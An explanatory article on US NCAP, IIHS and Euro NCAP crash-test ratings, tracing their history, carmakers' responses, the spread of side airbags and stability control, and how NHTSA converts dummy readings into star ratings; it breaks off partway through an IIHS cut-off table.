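# Crash-test ratings and the spread of car safety features without mandates

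## What is a crash-test rating, and how does it differ from a safety law?

A crash-test rating is a published grade for a new car, usually a number of stars or a word such as "good" or "poor". It summarises how well the car protected instrumented dummies in laboratory crashes and, in newer schemes, how well it avoids crashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety standards, set up the oldest program, the New Car Assessment Program, in 1978 and first published results for 1979 models. It is now called US NCAP because other countries later borrowed the name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has graded cars since 1995. Euro NCAP, an association of European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, has done so since 1997.

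None of these bodies can keep a car off the market by giving it a bad grade. Their founders hoped publicity would lead carmakers to build safer cars without being ordered to, but many carmakers disputed this in the early years.

### The buyer's problem

Buyers can judge a car's noise, comfort and acceleration on a test drive, but not whether the pillar between the doors will hold when a van hits it. They learn little more from years of ownership, because serious crashes are rare. *Shopping for Safety*, a mid-1990s study by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calculated that the average American driver had a crash of some kind once in 16 years, and that a death occurred once in every 4,300 years of driving.

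Pooled records of deaths by model are of limited help because they reflect the driver as well as the car. Sports cars are stable and brake well, the committee noted, yet they had some of the highest death rates of any class. Many drivers also see no need to research car safety. Most rate their own driving as better than average, and some assume the government has already dealt with safety. One member of an NHTSA focus group said of the equipment federal law requires, "I trust those features."

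Suppose one carmaker spends an extra $150 per car on stronger doors and padding, while a rival spends nothing extra and charges $150 less. Many buyers might gladly pay the difference, but they cannot see what they would get for it, and the rival can also advertise its cars as safe. A long-standing reputation for safety reduces this problem for a few brands. For the rest, spending on protection may bring in no extra sales, so a firm that watches its costs will spend less on it than its customers would want.

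The US Congress tried to fix this in 1972, when it directed NHTSA to publish comparative information on how well cars protect people in a crash. NHTSA later explained the theory behind that law in a notice in the Federal Register (1987), which said that buyers who have valid comparisons will use them, and that carmakers will then improve their products. Buyers might not use the comparisons, and carmakers might not respond if they do. But carmakers can also improve their cars when few buyers use the comparisons, because expecting buyers to look at them is reason enough to redesign a car.

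### A pass mark and a comparison

The older remedy is the mandatory standard, under which a regulator sets a minimum level of performance and a car that falls below it may not be sold. In the United States, carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA runs its own tests to check compliance. In Europe, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the maker then certifies that each car it builds conforms to the approved type.

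A crash-test rating compares how well cars perform beyond the minimum that safety law requires. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, explains that NHTSA took two of the crash tests from the federal standards and ran them 5 miles per hour faster, so that differences between cars would show. The frontal test was run at 35 mph instead of the 30 mph in the standard of the time. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had to absorb about 36 percent more of it. Two cars that both pass at 30 mph can perform very differently at 35. Similarly, a car that merely meets Europe's approval requirements receives no stars from Euro NCAP, according to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research.

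A safety standard protects every buyer, including those who never think about safety, but once a model has passed, its maker gains no legal benefit from making it safer. A rating rewards further improvement and lets buyers decide how much to pay for protection. However, a one-star car stays on sale, and the people who ride in it may not be the ones who chose it. The National Academies committee therefore treated information as a complement to regulation, with buyers choosing among cars that all meet legal minimums.

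A safety standard applies to every new vehicle of a given kind, but raters must choose which models to test. NHTSA chose 37 vehicles of model year 2025 for its star ratings. Together with earlier models that had not changed significantly, they were to bring coverage to about 87 percent of the new fleet. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* puts the program's coverage at around 90 percent of new cars sold. The gaps are small, but a maker of low-volume cars can still avoid a rating, even though it must comply with the law.

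Ratings and law partly overlap in the United States. Congress required new passenger vehicles to carry their US NCAP results on the window price sticker, and NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2006) applied the rule to vehicles built from 1 September 2007. If NHTSA has not rated a car, the carmaker must state that on the sticker. The law requires carmakers to disclose any rating a car has received, but not to earn a good one.

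### Who runs the programs, and who pays

Money from carmakers could compromise an outside test, so US NCAP and IIHS buy the cars they test. NHTSA buys its test cars at random from dealers across the country rather than taking them from the makers, according to *Safety Ratings*, a guide from the American motoring club AAA. IIHS also buys from dealers. If a maker asks for a test outside the regular schedule, the maker reimburses the institute for the car, according to IIHS's *About our tests*.

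Euro NCAP relies more on the industry. It says that a full assessment needs at least six cars and costs several hundred thousand euros. The sponsor who nominates a model pays for the assessment, and is often the manufacturer. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) also lets the sponsor choose the laboratory unless there are compelling reasons against it, though no make may use the same laboratory more than three times in a row. Euro NCAP controls how it obtains the cars. If anyone finds a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP repeats the test and uses stricter methods to select cars for the maker's next two models, such as taking them from dealers' stock.

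| | US NCAP | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | NHTSA, a federal agency | An independent non-profit institute | An association of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers |
| Paid for by | The federal government; makers pay for optional retests | Car insurers and their associations | The sponsor of each test: a member or the carmaker |
| First ratings | 1979 models | 1995 | 1997 |
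| Choice of cars | Expected big sellers, redesigned cars, cars with improved safety equipment | The institute's schedule, plus makers' requests | Members, makers or third parties nominate |
| Source of cars | Random purchase from dealers | Purchase from dealers | Dealers, factories or random selection from production |
| Form of result today | One to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor | Zero to five stars, valid for six years |
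| Legal force | No minimum grade; the window sticker must show the result | None | None |
| Main sources | GAO, AAA, Federal Register | IIHS | Euro NCAP, Euro NCAP |

In 1986 NHTSA proposed the optional retests in the American column, which would let carmakers pay for a new test of an improved model. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, warned that the carmakers' money would cast doubt on the results. NHTSA answered that the testing facility would buy the car at random, that an independent laboratory would crash it, and that the agency would publish any valid result, good or bad. Such rules limit what a paying carmaker can influence, but the carmaker still chooses which models to put forward. That is one reason it matters that Euro NCAP's members also nominate cars, each sponsoring at least one test a year.

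The programs also change at different speeds. Euro NCAP revises its requirements every three years, while NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed planned updates to the American ratings.

### Two features: side airbags and stability control

Much of the argument about what ratings achieve concerns two pieces of equipment. They work at different moments, which affects what a crash test can show about them.

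A side airbag inflates between an occupant and the door or window when a sensor detects a side impact. The front of a car has a long crush zone that absorbs energy before it reaches the people inside, but the side has only a door and a few inches of space. The bag keeps the body from striking the inside of the car, or an outside object such as a pole or the bonnet of a tall vehicle, and spreads the force over a larger area. Some bags protect only the torso. A curtain airbag drops from the roof lining to cover the side windows and protect the head, and it also helps when a car rolls over. IIHS estimates that side crashes account for about a quarter of occupant deaths in American passenger vehicles, and cautions that the bags work only if the structure around them holds.

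Electronic stability control (ESC) works earlier, while the driver is losing control of the car. According to SWOV, the system compares the driver's steering with the car's actual course and, if the two differ, automatically brakes individual wheels. If a driver enters a left-hand bend too fast and the car starts to run wide, the system can brake the left rear wheel, and the drag on that side pulls the nose back into the bend. If the tail swings out instead, braking the right front wheel helps straighten the car.

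ESC mostly affects crashes in which a single car leaves the road, and the rollovers that often follow. SWOV cites an assessment of 15 international studies, which found that the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash was 30 to 50 percent lower in ordinary cars with ESC than in those without it, and 50 to 70 percent lower in SUVs. The risk of a fatal rollover was 70 to 90 percent lower. Cars with and without ESC can differ in other ways, as can their drivers, but gaps this large are hard to explain by those differences alone.

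A side-impact crash test can measure how well a side airbag works, provided that the barrier threatens the part of the body that the airbag protects. It can't measure the benefit of electronic stability control (ESC), which acts before impact to prevent the crash. A rating program that wants to reward ESC must test it separately or give cars credit for having it. In 2005, GAO still listed rating crash-avoidance technology as an opportunity for US NCAP. Any claim that crash tests spread ESC therefore needs closer scrutiny than the same claim about side airbags.

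### What counts as "fitted"?

The usual measure of a feature's spread is its fitment rate, the share of new cars equipped with it. The term doesn't specify whether to count models or cars sold, or whether to count a feature that buyers can get only by paying extra. The following example uses an invented market with four models.

| Model | Cars sold | Availability of the feature | Cars sold with it |
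|---|---|---|---|
| City car | 500,000 | Not available | 0 |
| Family hatchback | 300,000 | Option, chosen by 10% of buyers | 30,000 |
| SUV | 150,000 | Option, chosen by 40% of buyers | 60,000 |
| Luxury saloon | 50,000 | Standard | 50,000 |

Three of the four models offer the feature, so a press release could give the fitment rate as 75 percent. Only one has it as standard, which gives a rate of 25 percent. Of the million cars sold, 140,000, or 14 percent, have it. All three percentages are correct, but only the last measures the share of new cars that have the feature.

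Raters have had to decide whether to count optional safety equipment, and their decisions affect what carmakers do. Euro NCAP's basic rating generally counts equipment only if it is standard on the whole model range throughout the area Euro NCAP covers, and equipment that owners must pay for by subscription does not qualify. A carmaker may also seek a second, higher rating for cars with an optional safety pack, but it must commit to fitting the pack to at least 50 percent of the cars it sells, on average, while the rating is valid. By contrast, NHTSA agreed in 1987 to publish retests of cars with optional safety equipment, hoping that publicity would encourage carmakers to install it more widely.

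A fitment rate also covers only new cars, and the share of all cars on the road that have the feature lags far behind. ESC has been compulsory on new cars in Europe since 2014, yet SWOV reports an estimate that only 57 percent of Dutch cars had it in 2020.

### The causal question

Side airbags and ESC both spread through the market before the law required them in every new car, and IIHS claims some of the credit. It says that the spread of side airbags and the strengthening of car bodies are "in large part a direct result" of its testing, and points out that only about one in five vehicles earned a good grade when its side tests began in 2003, whereas nearly all current designs do. IIHS's *Who we are* also says that the institute hastened the arrival of ESC ahead of federal requirements, but it cites the institute's research on how many crashes ESC prevents. Even if that research sped up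 the adoption of ESC, this would not show that grading cars has a similar effect.

When a feature spreads before a law requires it, it is hard to tell how much ratings contributed, because there are always other possible explanations. The parts may have become cheaper, as happened with ESC once most cars had the antilock brakes it builds on. A carmaker may add a feature because a competitor is advertising it. Or the industry may expect a law. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so a firm that expects a requirement will often design for it early, and its early compliance can look like a voluntary improvement.

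These causes cannot be neatly divided into shares because they affect each other. A good grade gives rivals something to advertise, and a maker is more likely to chase the grade when the parts are cheap. It is more sensible to ask what the fitment rate would have been each year without the rating, with everything else unchanged. The feature may well have reached every car anyway, only later, but the rating's effect would still be large. The National Academies committee put American sales at about 15 million new passenger vehicles a year. At that rate, a rating that brings the whole rise in fitment from zero to 100 percent forward by one year puts the feature in roughly 15 million additional cars.

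A fitment rate that rises alongside cars' grades is compatible with all of the explanations above, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the rating. Researchers therefore have to look for indirect signs. They can check whether fitment rose after a rater announced a new test, or only after a regulator proposed a rule. They can also compare features that earned credit in the ratings with similar ones that did not, and look at countries that had a rating but no prospect of a law.

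## How did carmakers react to the first published results?

The 1972 law behind the American ratings was Title II of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act. According to *Five Years of New Car Assessment Program* (1985), Congress also told the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to find ways of measuring how easily a car is damaged and how easy it is to diagnose and repair. NHTSA took six years to set up the crash ratings. The program was in NHTSA's Office of Market Incentives when GAO reviewed it in the 1990s.

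### Why 35 mph

Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, launched the program. Much of its early history comes from her and Jack Gillis, who wrote its first guide for car buyers, and both had reason to remember it as a success.

In a 2019 speech published by the Australian road-safety partnership NRSPP, Claybrook said that she wanted carmakers to go beyond the 30 mph crash test in the safety standard but could not raise the standard. The department had issued its airbag rule, which used a 30 mph test, in July 1977 after ten years of dispute, and she saw no political chance of making it stricter soon. Two of her engineers, Jim Hackney and Ken Digges, suggested crashing cars at 35 mph and publishing the results, which NHTSA could do without a new standard.

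NHTSA's press releases from 1979 support her account of the airbag dispute. On 1 October, she protested against General Motors' decision not to offer passenger airbags on its 1981 models. She said GM had pledged to put airbags in a million cars of model year 1974 but had built only 10,000 such cars between 1974 and 1976. After that, she had little reason to rely on the industry's promises.

Claybrook also credits a conversation in the spring of 1978, in which GM's president, Pete Estes, told her that GM checked its cars against the 30 mph standard by crashing them at 31. She had assumed that carmakers left a margin of 4 or 5 mph to allow for manufacturing variation. Nobody else has confirmed the conversation, and she says she kept it to herself for forty years.

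To choose the test speed, NHTSA crashed a 1980 Chevrolet Citation at 35, 40 and 48 mph. At 35 mph the car met the injury limits in the federal standard. At 40 mph the driver dummy's head reading went slightly over the limit and the fuel system failed, and at 48 mph the passenger compartment was severely distorted. NHTSA regarded the Citation as one of the safest new cars on the market. It chose 35 mph, a speed at which a good car of the day could pass, which made it harder to argue that the test was impossible.

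The program had no budget in 1979, so Claybrook "redirected" money meant for enforcing the safety standards. NHTSA ran its compliance crashes at 35 mph instead of 30. If a car met the legal limits at the higher speed, one crash served both the program and enforcement. If it did not, NHTSA crashed a second car at 30 mph to see whether it broke the law. Carlson's 1979 test report describes such crashes of a BMW, a Ford Fiesta, a Saab, a Toyota Corolla and a Volvo, which served both the new program and three safety standards covering windscreens and fuel systems.

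### Five passes out of 48

The news agency UPI reported the results for 48 models. Its story must date from about the start of 1980, because it gives the road deaths for 1979. The models accounted for 85 percent of the cars built in the United States in 1978 and 40 percent of those imported. Five passed every test: the Plymouth Horizon, Ford Mustang, Dodge Magnum, Chrysler Cordoba and the Citation. Every import failed. Claybrook told reporters that manufacturers had designed most of their cars to meet the 30 mph requirements "and not much more".

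Before star ratings existed, a car passed the frontal test if neither front-seat dummy exceeded the limits in the federal standard. These were a score of 1,000 on the head injury criterion, which engineers calculate from how sharply the head speeds up or slows down, and 60 times the force of gravity at the chest. The dummies wore seat belts, but NHTSA estimated in December 1979 that only 14 percent of American drivers did, so the results did not apply directly to most drivers.

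*Toyota's Safety Turnaround of the Early 1980s* (2026), a post on an enthusiast's blog, converts NHTSA's measurements into estimated risks of severe injury. For 1979 and 1980 models, the average risk was 71 percent in Japanese cars, 53 percent in European cars and 34 percent in American cars. On NHTSA's later star scale, the average Japanese or European car would have earned one star and the average American car three.

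Size does not fully explain the difference. D Magazine described NHTSA's crash tests of a Chevrolet Chevette and a Toyota Tercel, which weighed about the same. The front of each car crumpled, but little of the damage reached the Chevette's interior. In the Tercel, the crash threw the seats against a twisted dashboard, pushed the steering wheel back into the driver and jammed both doors. The magazine blamed the weak metal shell around the seats of Japanese cars.

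It is unclear when the public first saw any of these results. Claybrook remembers a huge press conference in the early spring of 1979, in the courtyard of the department's Washington headquarters, with results for 1978 models. But The Autopian, a motoring website that draws on NHTSA's test report, dates the program's first crash to 21 May 1979, when a Plymouth Champ hit the wall at 35.27 mph. Other accounts date the first release to 15 October 1979, which is possible but unconfirmed. The surviving NHTSA press releases from September to December don't mention the 35 mph tests, but numbers 90 and 91, which would fall between 10 and 17 October, are missing.

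The test report is the most reliable of these sources. If it is right, NHTSA had no results from the new program to announce in early spring. Claybrook may be thinking of an earlier experimental series, in which NHTSA crashed 35 vehicles that were on sale in 1978. Her dates are unreliable elsewhere in the speech, where she says Euro NCAP started 27 years after the American program, although the gap was 18 years.

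### Japanese redesigns and American complaints

Claybrook says that before the results came out, she invited representatives of all the Japanese manufacturers to lunch at a safety conference in Paris. She told them that their cars did badly at 35 mph and that NHTSA would publish the results by make and model. After a silence, they asked when. She dates the lunch to 1978, which is also hard to reconcile with a first test in May 1979. She says Japanese officials came to the press conference with statements about how they were upgrading their cars. If so, the prospect of publicity was enough to make the manufacturers act before any buyers had compared the results.

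The Honda Civic is the best-documented case. In the 1979 model, the driver dummy recorded 2,029 on the head injury criterion and 93 times the force of gravity at the chest, against limits of 1,000 and 60. By 1982, Hackney and a colleague at NHTSA were writing about how much better the 1981 Civic had done. Their paper dealt with seat belts and steering columns, which a carmaker can change without designing a new body, and that may be why Honda could move so fast. *Honda's Impressive Safety Turnaround of the Early 1980s* (2023) also reports that, across all the cars NHTSA tested, the average estimated risk of severe injury fell from 46 to 32 percent for drivers and from 50 to 28 percent for front passengers between the 1979–80 and 1982–84 models.

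That is a large fall in a few years, though the two averages cover different sets of cars. The ratings are also not the only possible cause. Carmakers were already making major changes to their models to meet fuel economy and emissions rules, as Claybrook acknowledged in October 1979, and this gave their engineers a chance to improve other things. They also expected a rule requiring automatic protection, by airbags or self-fastening belts, which under the 1977 timetable was to reach cars of every size within six years. A Japanese firm preparing a small car for that rule would have worked on the same head and chest readings, though only at 30 mph. Claybrook's story of the lunch suggests that the ratings caused the fall, but the averages are consistent with the other explanations too.

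American carmakers fought the program. Gillis, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019), recalls that they called the tests inaccurate, ineffective and misleading, and spent millions trying to end them. He finds this ironic, since their cars did best and the results gave them an advantage over Japanese competitors when they badly needed one. He guesses, without giving figures for either, that the Japanese spent less on redesigning their cars than the Americans spent on their campaign.

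American makers didn't rush to pass the test either. In January 1981, NHTSA announced that Chrysler's new K-cars had failed at 35 mph, along with Ford's Escort and its sister model, the Lynx, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (2)*. Chrysler was counting on the K-cars for its survival. Both companies had probably settled these designs before NHTSA published any results, so the failures aren't evidence that they ignored the ratings. Still, the failures show that a published test took longer to change some cars than the Civic's story suggests.

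Over a longer period, crash-test results improved across the industry. *Improvement Between Carmakers in the NHTSA 35-MPH Front Crash Test, 1979-1993* (2021) summarises a comparison that NHTSA released in 1993, in which models from 1987–93 did better on average than those from 1979–86. Volvo had the best average in both periods, and Peugeot and Renault had the worst.

In the first tests, in 1979, NHTSA also put a dummy of a six-year-old child in the back seat, wearing only a lap belt. Twelve cars produced usable readings, and in every one the dummy exceeded the injury limits by a wide margin. Its head readings averaged about two and a half times the driver's. NHTSA appears never to have published these figures, and it tested no more rear-seat dummies in the program for nearly 25 years. Any data on how rear-seat protection changed over the 1980s would allow a useful comparison with the front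 seats, where carmakers knew that buyers could see the results.

### The Car Book

Claybrook wanted the results in a form that ordinary buyers could use, although she says her senior staff thought this wasn't feasible. She gave the job to Gillis, a young NHTSA employee with a marketing degree. He produced *The Car Book*, a 68-page booklet that listed the crash results by make and model, along with other safety information. Claybrook offered it free on Phil Donahue's national television show, and 450,000 viewers asked for a copy.

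By her account, this infuriated the industry more than the tests had. Carmakers' leaders went to Washington to complain to the Secretary of Transportation, who summoned her. She told him that NHTSA routinely made crash data public and that the booklet only made the data easier to understand. When he said she should have warned him, she pointed out that his own office had approved the press release, and the matter ended there. The NRSPP speech is the only source for this meeting and for the 450,000 requests.

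The number of requests was large for a government booklet but small compared with the car market. In its 1979 releases, NHTSA put the domestic makers' annual sales at 10 million. Even if everyone who wrote in had been about to buy a car, they would have made up less than 5 percent of one year's customers. A request for a free booklet also doesn't show that the reader chose a safer car. The complaint to the Secretary is better evidence of the booklet's influence, because it suggests that carmakers expected buyers to care.

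Claybrook lost her job after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, and her successor stopped publishing *The Car Book*, the most readable version of the results. He continued the crash tests, which Claybrook attributes to their popularity. Gillis left the department and published the second edition privately with the Center for Auto Safety, and they had reached the 39th edition by 2019. They could continue the book only because private citizens could use the public data.

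### From pass or fail to the window sticker

Claybrook calls the next 14 years "hollow". NHTSA extended the program to light trucks and vans from model year 1983 but added no new kind of test. The five-star scale was introduced during the Clinton administration, and *Toyota's Safety Turnaround of the Early 1980s* dates it to 1994. Side-impact ratings followed in 1997.

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after hundreds of people had died in Ford Explorers that rolled over when their Firestone tyres failed. The act required NHTSA to use a driving test to rate how readily vehicles roll over. NHTSA published its first rollover ratings in 2001, calculated from each vehicle's shape, and later added the driving test. Claybrook says that carmakers "got the message" and that rollover deaths fell by almost a third within ten years. But electronic stability control was also spreading in that decade,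 so the ratings cannot account for the whole decline.

The window sticker took longest to arrive. In 1980, UPI reported a hope that the tests would lead to a comparative rating like the fuel economy figures on new cars. *Testimony of Joan Claybrook on suggestions for enhancements* (2007) traces the eventual sticker requirement to the Stars on Cars Act of 2005. The requirement took effect in 2007.

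Carmakers eventually stopped fighting the ratings and began quoting good results. In a press release on the 2001 Civic Coupe, Honda announced that it was one of the first two passenger cars to earn five stars for every tested seat in both front and side crashes. The other was a Volvo. Claybrook and Gillis complain that the ratings program has since stagnated.

### IIHS and the offset crash

IIHS published no ratings until 1995, although William Haddon, its president by 1979, had run NHTSA's first crash tests. Haddon was the agency's first head, and he ran the tests shortly before President Nixon dismissed him in February 1969. Claybrook, who had been his assistant, says the Nixon White House then prohibited new tests.

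When it did, it chose a different frontal crash from NHTSA's. In the federal test, the full width of the car hits a rigid wall. The whole front structure absorbs the energy and the car stops very abruptly, which puts a heavy load on the belts and airbags. In the offset crash it chose instead, only part of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Less of the structure absorbs the energy, so that side crushes further and is more likely to push the dashboard and footwell into the driver.

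The first comparison of cars that went through both full-width and offset crashes, using IIHS tests from 1995 and 1996, showed that the full-width test was the stricter check on belts and airbags, while the offset test gave a better idea of the risk to the lower legs. A car with good restraints but a weak body could do well in the federal ratings, and the offset test gave insurers a way to reveal that weakness.

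### Euro NCAP and the "impossible" fourth star

Until 1997 Europeans could not compare how cars performed in crashes, because nobody published the results of the legal tests. The backers of Euro NCAP included the British and Swedish governments, an international group of consumer testers, and the FIA, which governs world motor sport. Besides improving road safety, the FIA also wanted to protect racing. According to Evo, which cites the memoir of Max Mosley, the FIA's president at the time, he feared politicians might ban racing after a bad enough accident and thought work on road cars would give the sport a practical use.

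Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997 for seven "superminis", the smallest class of popular family car. The top grade was then four stars. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo each earned three. The Rover 100 earned one, and Rover withdrew it from sale a few months later. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* says that the result had put too many people off. This is the clearest early sign from either continent that a bad rating could end a car's sales. But the Rover 100 was a late version of the 1980 Austin Metro, so Rover had little reason to spend money on saving it.

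Carmakers attacked the tests. They said that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass, as The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) recalls, and that no car could ever earn four stars. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, remembers the same objections. In July 1997, five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 earned four stars. (What Car? names the V40, the estate version of the same car.)

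Euro NCAP's supporters like to cite this story, and it does refute the claim that four stars were impossible. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings made cars safer. Five months is far too short to design a car, so Volvo must have done most of the work on the S40's body before Euro NCAP published anything. In this case, the rating let buyers see protection that Volvo had already built.

Renault provides better evidence. The company had finished at the bottom of the American comparison, and its first Laguna earned a mediocre three stars in Europe. Evo reports that Renault was disappointed and made safety a priority for the models that followed. The new Mégane earned four stars. Euro NCAP then raised the maximum to five, and in June 2001 the second Laguna became the first car to earn it. What Car? attributes this to better head protection in side impacts and to seat belts that put less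 force on the chest. Renault had made the changes that the tests rewarded within about four years, roughly the time it takes to develop a new model. European law also introduced new crash requirements from 1998, but the second Laguna went well beyond what they required.

The European Commission notes that critics then shifted their objections to smaller cars, suggesting that five stars were too much to expect of a supermini. Renault's Modus earned five stars in November 2004, less than eight years after the best superminis had earned three out of a possible four.

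## How does a test crash become a star or a grade?

For the first 15 model years of US NCAP, buyers who wanted the results had to compare the dummies' measurements with the injury limits themselves. Few people know whether a head-injury score of 900 is worrying. *The New Car Assessment Program* (Hackney, Kahane and Quarles, 1994) says that consumers and journalists wanted a simpler format, and NHTSA's *The New Car Assessment Program Suggested Approaches for Future Program Enhancements* (2007) says that congressional spending committees also asked for better presentation. NHTSA based the stars it introduced for model year 1994 on the same kind of measurements.

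### From the wall to the dummy

In the 35 mph frontal test, a cable tows the car, with a belted dummy in each front seat, into a wall. Up to model year 2010, both dummies represented an average-size man, and the stars depended on the readings from their heads and chests.

A sensor in the dummy's head records its acceleration throughout the crash, in multiples of the force of gravity (g). Engineers reduce that record to one number, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

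HIC = the highest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The times are in seconds, and a computer tries every start and finish up to 36 milliseconds apart. The power of 2.5 makes a violent stop count for far more than a gentle one. A head that loses about 33 mph at a steady 50 g does so in 30 milliseconds and has an HIC of about 530. If it loses the same speed in half the time, at 100 g, its HIC is 1,500. An airbag lowers the HIC by giving the head more time to stop.

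For the chest, NHTSA simply used the peak deceleration in g, ignoring spikes shorter than three milliseconds.

### From the dummy to the star

A dummy has no bones to break, so NHTSA has to estimate what the same readings would mean for a person. It uses injury-risk curves, which researchers fit to laboratory data, much of it from tests on human cadavers. The curves are S-shaped, with risk rising slowly at low readings, steeply in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent. Before the 2011 revision, the formulas were:

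P(head) = 1 / (1 + exp(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + exp(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each formula gives the chance of a severe injury, meaning level 4 or worse on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale that trauma researchers use. NHTSA then combined the two:

Combined risk = 1 − (1 − P(head)) × (1 − P(chest))

The risk of a severe head or chest injury equals one minus the product of the chance of escaping a severe head injury and the chance of escaping a severe chest injury. GAO's *New Car Assessment Program* (2005) lists the range of risk for each star rating. A risk of up to 10 percent earned five stars, up to 20 percent four, up to 35 percent three, up to 45 percent two, and anything higher one.

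If a driver dummy records a HIC of 600 and a chest reading of 45 g, the head formula gives a risk of 1 / (1 + exp(2.914)), or 5.2 percent, and the chest formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(2.4315)), or 8.1 percent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.948 × 0.919, about 13 percent, so the driver's seat earns four stars. The table also includes a car that exactly meets the old pass mark and the reported average for drivers in the 1979 tests.

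| | HIC | Chest | Head risk | Chest risk | Combined risk | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented car | 600 | 45 g | 5.2% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 4 |
| Car exactly at the pass mark | 1,000 | 60 g | 18.1% | 19.9% | 34.4% | 3 |
| Average driver, 1979 models | 1,223 | 57.3 g | 32.6% | 17.1% | 44.1% | 2 |

The 1979 averages come from Car Safety Dance, an enthusiast's blog, not NHTSA, and cover only the 20 drivers with usable data. The tests also predate the dummy for which NHTSA later used these curves. The blog's *Car safety circa 1979* (2017) averages 52 tests of 1979 and 1980 models and gets a HIC of 1,288 and 57.0 g, which works out at 48 percent, or one star.

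Even with perfect data, a risk calculated from average readings would only be illustrative, because risk doesn't rise in a straight line with the reading. A few cars with very high readings can make the average risk much higher than the risk calculated from the average reading. For example, two drivers with HICs of 446 and 2,000 also average 1,223. The formula gives a head-injury risk of 33 percent for a HIC of 1,223, but the two drivers' risks are 3 and 88 percent, which average 46 percent.

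The combining rule also treats head and chest injuries as independent, though a frail person may be more likely to suffer both. In the four-star example, if everyone with a severe head injury also had a severe chest injury, the combined risk would be only 8 percent, and the seat would earn five stars. NHTSA considered other methods in 2008 and kept this one.

### What the 2011 revision changed

By model year 2007, 98 percent of the vehicles NHTSA tested earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal crash test, so the stars did little to distinguish one vehicle from another. NHTSA had not substantially revised its criteria since it first set them. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) announced a new rating scheme for model year 2010, but NHTSA (2008) then postponed the scheme to model year 2011.

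NHTSA kept the wall and the speed the same but replaced the average-man dummy in the passenger seat with one representing a small woman. It added the neck and thighs to the rating and shortened the maximum HIC window to 15 milliseconds. It also began rating the chest by deflection, the distance the ribcage is pushed in, instead of deceleration. Carmakers already met the 60 g deceleration limit easily, and NHTSA expected that measuring deflection would encourage better belts and airbags.

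The star ratings had not counted thigh loads, so some bad results did not lower a car's rating. Across 399 frontal tests of 1998 to 2006 models, NHTSA recorded 62 thigh loads above the level at which it estimated a 25 percent risk of moderate or worse injury.

The new curves mostly estimate the chance of a serious injury, level 3 or worse, instead of a severe one. For the thigh, NHTSA starts at level 2, because a shattered kneecap is rarely fatal but often disabling. It combines the risks as before, but for four body regions instead of two. It then divides the result by 15 percent, roughly the average risk for the driver in a 2008 model, to get a relative risk score. A score of 1.00 means the same risk as that baseline, and 0.50 means half.

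| Stars | Combined risk, up to model year 2010 | Combined risk, from model year 2011 | Relative risk score, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | Under 10% | Under 0.67 |
| 4 | 11–20% | 10% to under 15% | 0.67 to under 1.00 |
| 3 | 21–35% | 15% to under 20% | 1.00 to under 1.33 |
| 2 | 36–45% | 20% to under 40% | 1.33 to under 2.67 |
| 1 | 46% or more | 40% or more | 2.67 or more |

The two risk columns measure different injuries, so a 12 percent risk in one is not equivalent to 12 percent in the other. NHTSA put the 2008 average on the border between three and four stars and tried to reserve five stars for roughly the best 15 percent of cars. Legal compliance alone now gives a car a low rating. NHTSA calculated that a car meeting the frontal limits with a 20 percent margin would have a risk of about 52 percent, which gets one star. Actual cars do far better. In one frontal test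 under the newer rules, NHTSA recorded a driver HIC of 315 against a threshold of 700, and chest compression of 25 millimetres against a threshold of 63.

The revision also introduced an overall score, which combines the relative risks with weights of 5/12 for frontal crashes, 4/12 for side crashes and 3/12 for rollover. The weights reflect how many injuries to belted occupants come from each type of crash. For rollover, NHTSA tests only how likely the vehicle is to roll over in a single-vehicle crash, and assumes that the relative risk of injury is the same.

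IIHS and others worried that a single score would hide a bad result, and it can. A car that scores 1.05 in the frontal test, slightly worse than the baseline, earns three stars for that test. If it scores 0.30 in the side tests and 0.50 for rollover, its overall score is 0.66, which earns five stars. Partly for this reason, NHTSA continued to publish the separate ratings.

Carmakers disagreed about the weights. General Motors wanted to weight each seat by how often people sit in it, so the driver's result would count most. Ford wanted a plain average of driver and passenger. NHTSA sided with Ford, because under GM's method a maker would gain little by protecting the rear seat, where the dummy in the side test generally showed a higher risk than the one in the driver's seat. NHTSA therefore considered which designs the weights would encourage, as well as how often injuries actually occurred.

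### How IIHS reaches a grade

NHTSA bases its stars only on the dummies' readings. After a frontal crash, IIHS engineers also grade how well the car's structure held up, including how far the footwell, dashboard and steering column moved towards the driver. They grade the dummy's readings for each part of the body, and they watch film of the crash to see how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. The film matters because a dummy can record a low HIC when its head slides past the airbag and happens to miss everything hard, while a slightly taller driver might hit something.

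IIHS compares each reading with fixed cut-offs rather than converting the readings into a combined probability. Some of the cut-offs in IIHS's *Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2004) are as follows.

| Measure | Good up to | Acceptable up to | Marginal up to | Poor |
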